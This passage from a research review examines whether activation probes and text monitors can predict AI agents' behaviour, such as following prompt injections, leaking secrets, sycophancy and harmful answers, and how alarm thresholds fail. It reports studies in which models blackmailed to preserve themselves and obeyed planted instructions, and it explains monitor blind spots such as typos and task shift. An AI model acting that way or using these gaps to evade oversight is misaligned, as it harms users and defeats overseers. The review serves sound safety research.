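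| Mendi and Bent | Whether the model speaks or stays silent | AUROC 0.664 | 0.631 from the text alone |
| Han and colleagues, puzzles | The final answer | 17.8% correct | 18.0% for guessing |

Much of the variation probably comes from how much the model has to work out. Choosing whether to call a tool mostly requires comparing the request with a short list, which the model can do while reading the prompt. The puzzles require several linked steps. Llama-3.1-8B answered 17.8% of them correctly when it had to answer without writing any reasoning, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% with reasoning. A model that can't reach an answer without its reasoning can't have that answer in its activations before the reasoning starts.

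The conversation task is similar in this respect. The original Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent with its reasoning turned off, but at only 23.2% with reasoning on. Because the reasoning so often reversed the model's choice, an early probe had little chance of predicting the outcome. Running a model with and without its reasoning may give a rough idea of where early prediction can work. The prompt may largely determine the choice if both versions nearly always act alike, but if they often differ, a monitor will probably have to wait for the reasoning before it can predict the action.

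Where researchers take the reading explains another part of the disagreement. At the last prompt token, the model can combine everything it has read, while its state in the middle of the reasoning may mostly reflect the next few words. Han and colleagues deliberately chose positions where the next name was wrong, which are the hardest places to find the final answer. The final answer was much easier to read when they studied multiple-choice reasoning with a probe that could use all the preceding text. But the kind of probe can't explain all of the disagreement, since Mendi and Bent used linear probes just before the reasoning, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, and got a far lower score.

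An agent that finds an attacker's instruction in a web page may have more to work out than a model matching a request to a list of tools. It has to weigh the instruction against the user's request, and possibly against a policy. Fayyazi and colleagues tested agents facing a similar choice, and the agents' violations were much easier to predict after the reasoning than before it.

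## How far a reasoning model's behaviour can be predicted midway

When a probe predicts a tool call that the model then doesn't make, the probe's prediction may have been wrong about the model, or the model may have been likely to make the call but did something else by chance. Researchers can distinguish these cases by resampling from points within the chain of thought.

### Ten continuations after every sentence

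Kortukov and colleagues predicted the behaviour of four open models throughout their reasoning, on six tests with two possible outcomes each. In three tests, the model chose between two written options, one of which favoured an immediate reward, money or the model's own survival. In the other three, it wrote freely, and the researchers recorded whether it complied with a harmful request, followed an instruction planted in its input, or reassured a user who was in the wrong (a form of sycophancy).

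The models wrote ten responses to each of 100 prompts per test. The researchers cut every response after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. (Their appendix instead lists 30 continuations for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.)

Depending on the model and test, 23% to 88% of prompts led to both outcomes within the ten responses. For the DeepSeek model, most prompts led to both in every test. On such prompts, no reading taken before the reasoning began could have correctly predicted the outcome of every response.

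On the remaining prompts, all ten responses agreed, and Kortukov and colleagues say this means the model has effectively decided before it reasons. But a model may need its reasoning to reach the same answer every time, so a probe may still fail to detect the outcome in the early activations.

While the outcome is still open, the likely result can change suddenly or gradually. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a resampling study, looks for "forking tokens", single tokens whose replacement would lead to a very different outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a more gradual change. They collected 40 chains of thought in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and resampled the rest of the reasoning 100 times from the end of each sentence. The more of the original reasoning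 they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence that a monitor could have identified as the moment of commitment.

Macar and colleagues also resampled runs in which four models blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether blackmail followed. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing a man about his affair, had a larger effect. A monitor may therefore learn little about what the model will do from the most alarming sentence in a chain of thought.

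Steering experiments offer some independent evidence that resampling measures how undecided an outcome is. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that the more uncertain a model was at a given token, the easier it was to steer by changing its activations.

### Estimating the odds from an activation

Resampling every response this way would be impractical for a company, so Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the same probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence. They trained on 100 prompts per test and evaluated on another 100. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 0.5 as the resampled probability. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and test, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them. In the three free-writing tests, the estimates were typically off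 by 0.1 to 0.2.

These figures cover sentences from the whole response, including the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. Kortukov and colleagues also compared the probes only with random guesses and the average for each test, not with a text-based predictor.

A further experiment shows that the probes detect more than whether a prompt is risky. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one for which a nonlinear version of the probe predicted the lowest probability of the behaviour. All ten candidates followed the same prompt, so a probe that had only learned which prompts are risky could not have distinguished between them. This selection cut the DeepSeek model's rate of sycophancy from 69.7% to 13.8%, and its rate of following planted instructions from 61.6% to 28.2%. For QwQ-32B, the largest model, the rate of following planted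 instructions fell only from 86.0% to 77.7%. The probe may still have relied on the candidates' text, which a text monitor could also read.

### Why a detector of finished behaviour forecasts poorly

Many monitors and steering vectors are built from examples of finished behaviour. To build a refusal detector, for instance, researchers might collect activations while a model is writing refusals and while it is writing helpful answers. Kortukov and colleagues tested whether such a detector can also predict behaviour before it occurs. They trained a second set of probes only on activations from final answers, then applied them to sentences earlier in the response.

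In all six tests, these probes predicted future behaviour much worse than probes trained on sentences from the whole response. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent behaviour in the text (detection features) differently from behaviour that is likely to come (prediction features).

For the mail agent, a probe trained on activations recorded while agents write an email that leaks information would learn to recognise a leak in progress. It might give no warning while the agent is still reasoning about the attacker's instruction. For early warning, developers need to train the probe on activations from before the action, labelled with what the agent did later.

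### The ceiling set by chance

Even a perfect probe cannot predict the outcome of a random draw. Suppose a behaviour follows from the current point with probability p, and a monitor that knows p predicts the behaviour with probability q. The monitor is right when it says yes and the behaviour follows, or says no and it doesn't:

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

As q changes, this expression follows a straight line, so it is largest when q is either 0 or 1. The best strategy is always to name the likelier outcome, which gives

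best accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

If the outcome is certain on 60% of prompts and has a probability of 0.7 on the other 40%, the best possible accuracy on single runs is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

More data or computing power could not improve a monitor that scored 88% on these prompts. AUROC has a similar ceiling. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, a probe that outputs both probabilities exactly has an AUROC of 0.90.

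The best possible accuracy in predicting a model's action tends to rise as the model writes, because part of the uncertainty resolves. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of taking an action after reading the prompt, and its first sentence moves that chance to 90% or 10% with equal probability. The best possible accuracy is then 50% before that sentence and 90% after it. An early monitor is therefore limited to lower accuracy than a late one, even if both read the activations perfectly.

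Kortukov and colleagues' probes were scored on identifying the more likely behaviour, not the outcome of one run, so this ceiling does not apply to the 64–91% they report. A perfect probe would score 100% if the labels were exact. The probes would score lower at predicting single runs. For example, if a probe identifies the more likely behaviour 80% of the time on prompts where that behaviour has a probability of 0.7, it predicts a single run correctly 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time.

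However, their labels are not exact. If the true probability is 0.6, ten continuations will show the behaviour five times or fewer 37% of the time. The label is then at most 0.5, and a probe that correctly reports 0.6 counts as wrong. With 30 continuations, this happens about 18% of the time. Sampling noise may also explain a good part of the reported errors of 0.1 to 0.2, because at a true probability of 0.7, a perfect probe would differ from a ten-sample estimate by 0.11 on average.

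For rare harms, a monitor is more useful if it estimates the probability of harm than if it predicts the more likely outcome. If 2% of continuations end in a leak, predicting no leak every time is right 98% of the time but catches no leaks. A monitor that reports the 2% risk lets the company send this situation to a slower check, since most others may carry far less risk. Scoring estimates only by whether they fall on the correct side of 50% treats 2% and 45% as the same.

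### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text it has read and its learned parameters, or weights. Anyone who had both could recompute every activation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence formally. Let Y be the future behaviour, O everything the model has read and written so far, and A the activations. Since O determines A for a given model,

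I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once an observer knows O, learning A provides no further information about Y. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the inequality to probes and summarises it as the rule that processing data can only lose information.

The result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power who has learned how this particular model behaves. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the gap between this observer and a real one with an intercepted coded message that contains the enemy's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the formal sense, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, a probe reads a language model's activations after the model has done a lot of work on the text, and a small text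 classifier would have to reproduce that work.

When a probe beats a text comparator, this shows that the comparator, with its training data and computing power, failed to extract something that the probe could. It doesn't show that the model was hiding an intention that the text could not reveal. The exception is a comparator that sees only part of the text. If a company hides a model's chain of thought from an outside monitor, the activations can contain information that the monitor's text lacks.

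Gao measured the practical advantage of an activation probe over a text comparator by predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it had written any of its response. The comparator was unusually strong because it combined word statistics with three forecasts from a larger language model. On 762 requests outside the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.942 and the comparator 0.907. With thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, the probe detected 70.7% of refusals and the comparator 62.3%. Combining the two detected no more refusals than the probe alone. The probe needed no second language model, but most of what it predicted was also predictable from the text of the request.

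### Running a copy ahead

The most direct way to use the text and the weights is to run the model. A company could pause a response, let several copies continue from the same point, and see what they do. With enough copies it would learn p, which is the most anyone can know about the next run before the random draws are made. The company would need no labelled examples, and situation cues could not mislead it. A probe approximates this procedure using less computation.

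Sampling continuations takes far more computation than a linear probe, which needs only one weighted sum for each reading. Suppose a response has 50 sentences of 40 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens in total. Generating ten continuations after every sentence would take about 490,000 more tokens. Ten continuations are also too few to reliably reveal a rare harm. If 2% of continuations end in a leak, all ten will be safe 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak would require about 150.

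For many responses, a company doesn't need to predict what the model will do. Reasoning by itself changes nothing outside the model, so the company can let the model finish, inspect the answer or tool call, and then decide whether to release it. Predicting earlier saves computation, and it matters more when users see the text as the model writes it. It can also help when the finished tool call doesn't reveal whether the action is harmful.

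Running copies of the model ahead can predict its behaviour only up to the next event outside the model. Once the mail agent has read the attacker's web page, copies can continue up to their next tool call, and the company can intercept those calls before any email is sent. But if the agent's next step is to open a page it has not yet seen, a copy has to open the page too, or the company has to invent its contents. Opening a page may be harmless, but if a copy has to send an email to find out how someone will reply, it has already acted. A simulated mailbox could replace the real one, though it would only show what the agent does after a made-up reply. A probe has no access to the real reply either. At best, it can be trained on earlier cases to estimate how often situations like this one end badly.

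### Unsafe answers predicted from partial reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested early prediction on harmful requests, using open models whose training in mathematical and scientific reasoning had made them less likely to refuse. These models often wrote that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway, so the tone of the reasoning was a poor guide to the response.

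Each monitor first predicted from the complete reasoning whether the response would be safe. The probe was a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activation at the end of the reasoning. The text monitors included a classifier trained on the same task, several existing classifiers for harmful text, and GPT-4.1-nano. The table compares the probe with the best text monitor for each model on one set of requests. F1 depends on a chosen threshold; the area under the precision–recall curve, shown in the last two columns, covers all thresholds. Safe responses, which are rarer, count as positive.

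| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | Area, probe | Area, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the best F1 on every model, but across all thresholds it clearly beat the text monitors on only two of the five models, and a text classifier did better on R1-Llama-8B. Some of the probe's F1 advantage may therefore come from a better-placed threshold.

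People also found the task hard. Seven computer science students read the reasoning for 60 cases, and the probe, trained on 100 examples, outperformed them. Students who had studied those 100 examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant patterns such as the length of the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues then applied probes to unfinished reasoning. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes trained for this task predicted the safety of a response 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. Given five sentences or fewer, their F1 fell to 35 to 40 for the most distant predictions. The researchers did not run the text monitors on this task, so the probes' advantage over them has been shown only for complete reasoning.

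Unexpectedly, probes trained on complete reasoning forecast better from unfinished reasoning than probes trained to look ahead. Their F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues took the training activations for these probes from the end of the reasoning, before the response began, so the probes were already predicting, though only over a short distance. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that detectors of finished behaviour forecast poorly. Probes trained to look ahead had a noisier training signal, because a label from 50 sentences later also depends on everything the model writes in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's response is largely settled early, but the steady rise in F1 only partly fits this, since later sentences kept adding information.

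### One token or the whole chain of thought

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) achieved much higher scores in a newer test on seven models, described in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They predicted harmful responses from activations over the prompt and the reasoning. Their best probes used max pooling, which keeps the strongest signal seen so far in each of many learned features. When trained on the models' own behaviour, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.972, compared with 0.660 to 0.878 for language models that judged the written reasoning.

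Probes that read only the last token averaged 0.720 across all training methods, compared with 0.925 for probes that used max pooling. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a single reading gave little information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar contrast for multiple-choice answers. Partway through the reasoning, linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, while probes that could use all the preceding tokens succeeded. The relevant information seems to appear at particular tokens.

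The high scores may not reflect prediction. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained probes to recognise harmful text, using labels that did not depend on what the model went on to do. On the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes scored within 0.03 of the ones trained on actual behaviour. The researchers present this as an easy way to get training data. The result also suggests that much of the score comes from recognising harmful content in the request or the reasoning, which often accompanies a harmful response.

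In 3% to 12% of samples, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught roughly 40% of them. That is useful, since a monitor that reads only the text has little evidence of harm in these cases, but it is far weaker than an AUROC of 0.97 suggests. The probes also transferred unevenly to a collection of requests they weren't trained on, with AUROCs ranging from 0.88 for one model to 0.31, worse than guessing, for another. A second classifier, which tracked how the probe's score changed during the reasoning and was trained on examples from the new collection, raised the range to 0.85–0.93.

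### Whether the model will succeed

Researchers have also tried to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* trained probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, but did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the same model reasons for longer, using GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The researchers read the model's activations at the end of each mathematics question and used them to predict whether the most common of its five answers would be right. For comparison, they made the same prediction from word frequencies in the question.

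| Reasoning setting | Correct answers | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, text comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned more, it succeeded more often, but the linear probe and the text comparator both got worse at predicting its success. The nonlinear probe recovered most of the loss at the high reasoning setting, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information was still there in a less accessible form. But these scores are averages over three sets of questions, and one set has only 30. The model solved 93.3% of those at the high setting and failed two. If the three sets count equally, a third of the average AUROC at that setting depends on how the probe ranked those two questions against the other 28.

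A larger test, on 2,975 competition questions, supports the main finding. The linear probe estimated how often the model would succeed on each question, and the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual success rates fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. The nonlinear probe did worse, at 0.11, so it is not a general solution. Some of the decline may be statistical, because when a model nearly always succeeds, its success rate varies little between questions, and five attempts measure that variation only roughly.

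A simpler explanation also fits the pattern: longer reasoning may make the outcome depend more on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads it. On programming problems, more reasoning barely changed the success rate (77% to 79%) or the probe's AUROC (0.71 to 0.69).

Reading more of the reasoning may not help much in predicting whether an answer will be correct. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' classifiers for mathematical errors came close to their best performance after only 5% of the reasoning. For harmful responses, accuracy kept improving as the model wrote. The best time to run a monitor therefore depends on what it is meant to predict.

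A monitor can also wait when an early reading is unclear. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt and let them answer only when they were confident enough to be right about 90% of the time. The probes answered in 83% of cases when predicting whether the model would refuse requests from a mix of malicious and harmless ones. When predicting whether it would decline a question as unanswerable, they answered in 44% of cases on one dataset and just over 15% on another. They tended to be slightly less accurate when the model wrote longer responses. A safety monitor built this way could act on the clear cases at once and read the others again later in the reasoning, when less of the outcome still depends on chance.

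## Warning of hijacked agents at a fixed false-alarm rate

A prompt injection attack hijacks an agent if the agent obeys the planted instructions, as the mail agent would if it forwarded the invoices. Gao tested activation monitors as alarms in four settings, including one with this kind of attack. In each setting, Gao set thresholds on one group of cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%, then counted detections and false alarms on new cases.

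### Predicting whether an agent will obey

One setting was AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and some tool results contain planted instructions. Gao used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The monitors took their reading right after the agent received a planted instruction, before it wrote its next output, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Every reading followed a planted instruction, so a monitor could not score well just by detecting one.

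Each case combined one user task with one planted instruction. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's outputs are partly random. A case counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one run in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction, and as a false alarm if it flagged at least one run in which the agent did not. In the test data, 38 cases had at least one run in which the agent obeyed, and 75 had at least one in which it did not. These counts include 31 cases that had both.

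The main activation monitor used the activations at the last token of the agent's input, and a secondary one used their average over the whole input. The text baseline combined word statistics, the tool names and task type, and three forecasts from a larger language model.

| Monitor | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
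| Text comparator | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Last-token activation | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token activation | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Average activation | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

The average-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected nothing at the 5% false-alarm limit. The other three detected more than half of the cases at the 10% limit, but their actual false-alarm rates were 18.7% to 20%, about twice that limit. Activations gave no clear advantage over the text.

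### How a monitor can rank well and miss every case

Both failures can occur with an AUROC of 0.92. In this invented example, a monitor gives these scores to 20 harmful cases and to two groups of 100 harmless ones, and raises an alarm when a score is above the threshold.

| Score | Harmful cases | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Harmless cases from new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
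| 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 92 | 80 |

Every harmful case outscores 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the other eight harmless cases score higher than any harmful case. Keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.9, and the monitor then detects none of the harmful cases.

A threshold of 0.6 meets the 10% false-alarm limit, catching every harmful case with only eight false alarms. On the new tasks, twelve more harmless cases score 0.7 instead of 0.5, which raises the false-alarm rate to 20%. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because those cases still rank below every harmful case.

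In Gao's data, the AUROC of 0.92 and the zero detections also differ because the AUROC compares single runs, while detections are counted by case. Gao set the threshold using the highest-scoring harmless run in each case, which makes it higher than a threshold based on single runs. The last-token monitor's AUROC was only 0.80 when Gao computed it by case.

A monitor's AUROC can fall while its performance at a given false-alarm limit improves. On the refusal-prediction task from the previous section, Gao retrained the activation probe to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC on the full test set fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% limit, the share of refusals it detected rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Retraining the probe in the same way for the 5% limit made detection much worse. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so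 it is an example of what can happen and not a recommended method.

### False alarms add up over a task

A monitor that reads every step of a long task has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% per reading and the readings are independent. The chance of getting through ten harmless readings without an alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

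1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

If each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% with five readings and 64% with twenty. Real readings are rarely independent. With ten readings, the chance would stay at 5% if the false alarms in a task always occurred together, and could reach 50% if they never did. A company therefore can't use the false-alarm rate per reading alone to predict how many tasks its monitor will interrupt.

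*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured warnings at a fixed false-alarm rate on a related problem. Qwen3-32B held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent openly asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds, so the model faced pressure from a colleague rather than prompt injection. Before each of the model's outputs, a linear probe predicted whether that output would reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of outputs in conversations where nobody asked for the secret.

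On new conversations, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. In conversations where the model kept the secret, the probe flagged 5.5% of outputs, and 59% of these conversations had at least one false alarm. They typically contained 23 scored outputs, so independent false alarms at a 5% rate would have affected about 69% of the conversations. The actual share was lower because false alarms tended to cluster in the same conversations. If every alarm stopped the agent, the monitor would still stop most of the agents that kept the secret.

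Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of these conversations triggered an alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaks in time. Requiring a text monitor to agree before raising an alarm did not help, since the best such pairing caught 9.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a company needs scores from harmless cases, and with too few of them it may choose one that is too low. Suppose it collects m independent harmless cases and uses their highest score as the threshold. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to score below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance of this is 0.95^m. For the company to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, this chance must be no more than 0.05:

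0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

A 5% limit on false alarms needs at least 59 cases, and a 10% limit needs at least 29. Ten runs of one task don't count as ten cases, because their scores are correlated.

Gao's second agent setting, ST-WebAgentBench, did not meet this requirement. An agent worked in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and before each browser action the monitors predicted whether the agent would fail its task. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.850 for the text comparator. But Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds, too few even for the 10% limit. In that situation Gao's procedure raises no alarms, and Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

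Researchers can always pick a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the data they have. *CURA* (2026), which describes alarms for agents that operate a computer, treats such a threshold only as a description of that data. It calls a threshold "certified" only if it has a statistical guarantee.

The guarantee causes the monitor to miss some attacks. In AgentDojo, Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting thresholds, which was enough to use the second-highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit. On average, only about 2% of new harmless cases would exceed that score, less than half the allowed rate. With more harmless cases, Gao could have set a lower threshold and might have detected more attacks. But harmless cases, however many there are, can establish only how often the monitor raises false alarms, not how many attacks it catches.

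### When new tasks differ from old ones

The guarantee also depends on new cases being like the ones used to set the threshold. For AgentDojo's 10% limit, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 100 harmless scores, which about 5% of new harmless cases should exceed on average. With the last-token monitor, 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (19%) exceeded it. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2% if the two groups had been alike. The test used different user tasks, and harmless runs on those tasks evidently tended to score higher.

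A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate overall but a much higher one on some tasks. At the 5% limit, the text comparator's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on the messaging tasks, which produced both of its false alarms. All of the monitors' correct detections also came from the messaging tasks, so at that limit they gave users of the other kinds of agent no protection.

Thresholds can also fail this way for monitors that don't use activations. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied a monitor of agents' recorded steps to 1,882 runs from another project. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected 4.8% of failed runs, about as many as random alarms at a 5% rate would catch.

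Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi added about three common typos to each message, which lowered one injection probe's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 12 percentage points. Resetting the threshold did not recover the whole loss.

A new threshold may also be insufficient when the topics change. Schwarz refitted the probes' thresholds on the pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, but the average of the rates at which the probes missed harmful requests and blocked legitimate ones was still 23% to 33%. New probes that Schwarz trained on labelled pairs distinguished the two kinds of request in all three models tested, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the original probes did not use it.

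Researchers can check for this problem before deployment by testing on data from a source not used in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this for probes that detect malicious prompts, leaving each of 18 datasets out of training in turn. The usual method, splitting each dataset into training and test parts, had overstated the probes' AUROC by 8.4 percentage points.

### Where activations improved the alarms

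Activations did better in Gao's two remaining settings, which involved single requests instead of agents at work. The first used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, and the monitor only had to recognise that a request was high-stakes. The second was the refusal-prediction task, and the figures below again exclude requests that appeared in the training data.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
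|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text comparator | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes requests | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes requests | Both combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text comparator | 0.907 | 62.3% | 74.0% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.942 | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| Refusals | Both combined | 0.943 | 70.7% | 77.4% |

The activation monitor detected more refusals than the text comparator, a strong baseline, and raised fewer false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8% at the 5% limit, compared with 3.3% for the text comparator, and 6.4% at the 10% limit, compared with 10.5%.

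For high-stakes requests, adding activations to the text comparator raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection at the 5% false-alarm limit by 26 percentage points. AUROC can therefore also understate how much a monitor's alarms have improved. But the comparator used only the words of the request, and a stronger one might have reduced the gain. The gain at the 10% limit was small enough to be due to chance.

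No monitor met Gao's target of 80% detection at both limits, though one that falls short could still serve as a first check.

The two agent settings give weaker evidence than the two request settings because they are small. Both used one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. Its 38 harmful cases were two short of the minimum Gao set in advance. Detecting 2 of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate from below 1% to about 18%.

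The results also depend on counting ten runs as one case. When Gao used only the first run of each case, the text comparator detected 36% of harmful cases at the 5% limit and the combined monitor detected 14%, though only 14 harmful cases remained. Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing an alarm or blocking an action, so we can't tell from the audit whether any of these monitors would be worth using.

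### Noticing an attack and obeying it

Probes do much better when they only have to detect whether an attack is present. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to tell whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of what the agent did next. They tested eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. On attacks, system prompts and task types all absent from training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data, so these figures may be slightly too high.

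The signal doesn't seem to depend on the agent's own plans. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on records of other models' runs, and a probe on Qwen3-8B detected the attacks about as well as probes on the models that produced those runs. A separate model can therefore detect an attack from the text, without access to the agent's internal states.

A probe that detects attacks can be a poor predictor of whether the agent will obey them. Kimi-K3 and two other models with strong signals obeyed the planted instructions only 1.6% of the time on average, so nearly every attack the probe correctly detected would be one the agent was about to ignore. Qwen3-8B obeyed in 47.2% of a set of difficult cases, even though its activations showed the attack just as clearly.

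Detecting the attack can be enough if the response to an alarm is mild. When the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues started the agent's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions. Qwen3-8B then obeyed the injected instructions in only 2.9% of the difficult cases, and its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Adding the passage at every step was about as effective against attacks but lowered success on ordinary tasks to 54.3%. Stopping an agent on a false alarm does more harm, as the next section describes.

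### A banner with scrambled text

A probe can score almost perfectly on this easier task without having learned to recognise an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can operate websites by reading screenshots. They added a banner with a planted instruction to some screenshots, and a linear probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998.

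They then changed the banner's contents but kept its position, colour and font. The table shows how well the same probe separated each version from clean screenshots and from the malicious banner.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
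| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious instruction from scrambled text, so it had mainly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. It tended to score the malicious instruction higher than a harmless one, so it may also be somewhat sensitive to meaning, but that comparison used only five harmless instructions.

They found a different fault when they planted the instructions in a page's underlying text or in a tool result. A classifier given four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, separated attacked steps from clean ones perfectly, while the activation probes had AUROCs of only 0.705 and 0.771. A live monitor couldn't make that length comparison because it would have no clean version, but a test set with such an obvious cue can't show that a probe is detecting the attack rather than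 the cue.

The test data contained only 20 attacked steps for each kind of attack. The model also replayed recorded actions instead of choosing its own, so Li and colleagues could not study whether it would have followed the attacker's instructions.

### How much is settled when the agent reads the attack

Predicting obedience may be harder partly because the agent's action is not yet fixed. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent first read the planted instruction, then resampled the rest four or eight times. They measured what share of the variation in outcomes was between situations rather than between runs from the same situation. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the share was 91%, so the outcome was mostly fixed once the agent had read the attack. With reasoning on, the share fell to 62%.

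Chance cannot explain all the errors that monitors make at that point. A monitor given the agent's rate of obeying in each situation could have reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the setting. Activation probes and text classifiers, tested on new user tasks, reached only 0.64 to 0.80. In the first fifth of the reasoning, the probes still did no better than the text classifiers. Activations can't contain more information than the text and weights that produce them, and here they didn't make that information easier to use.

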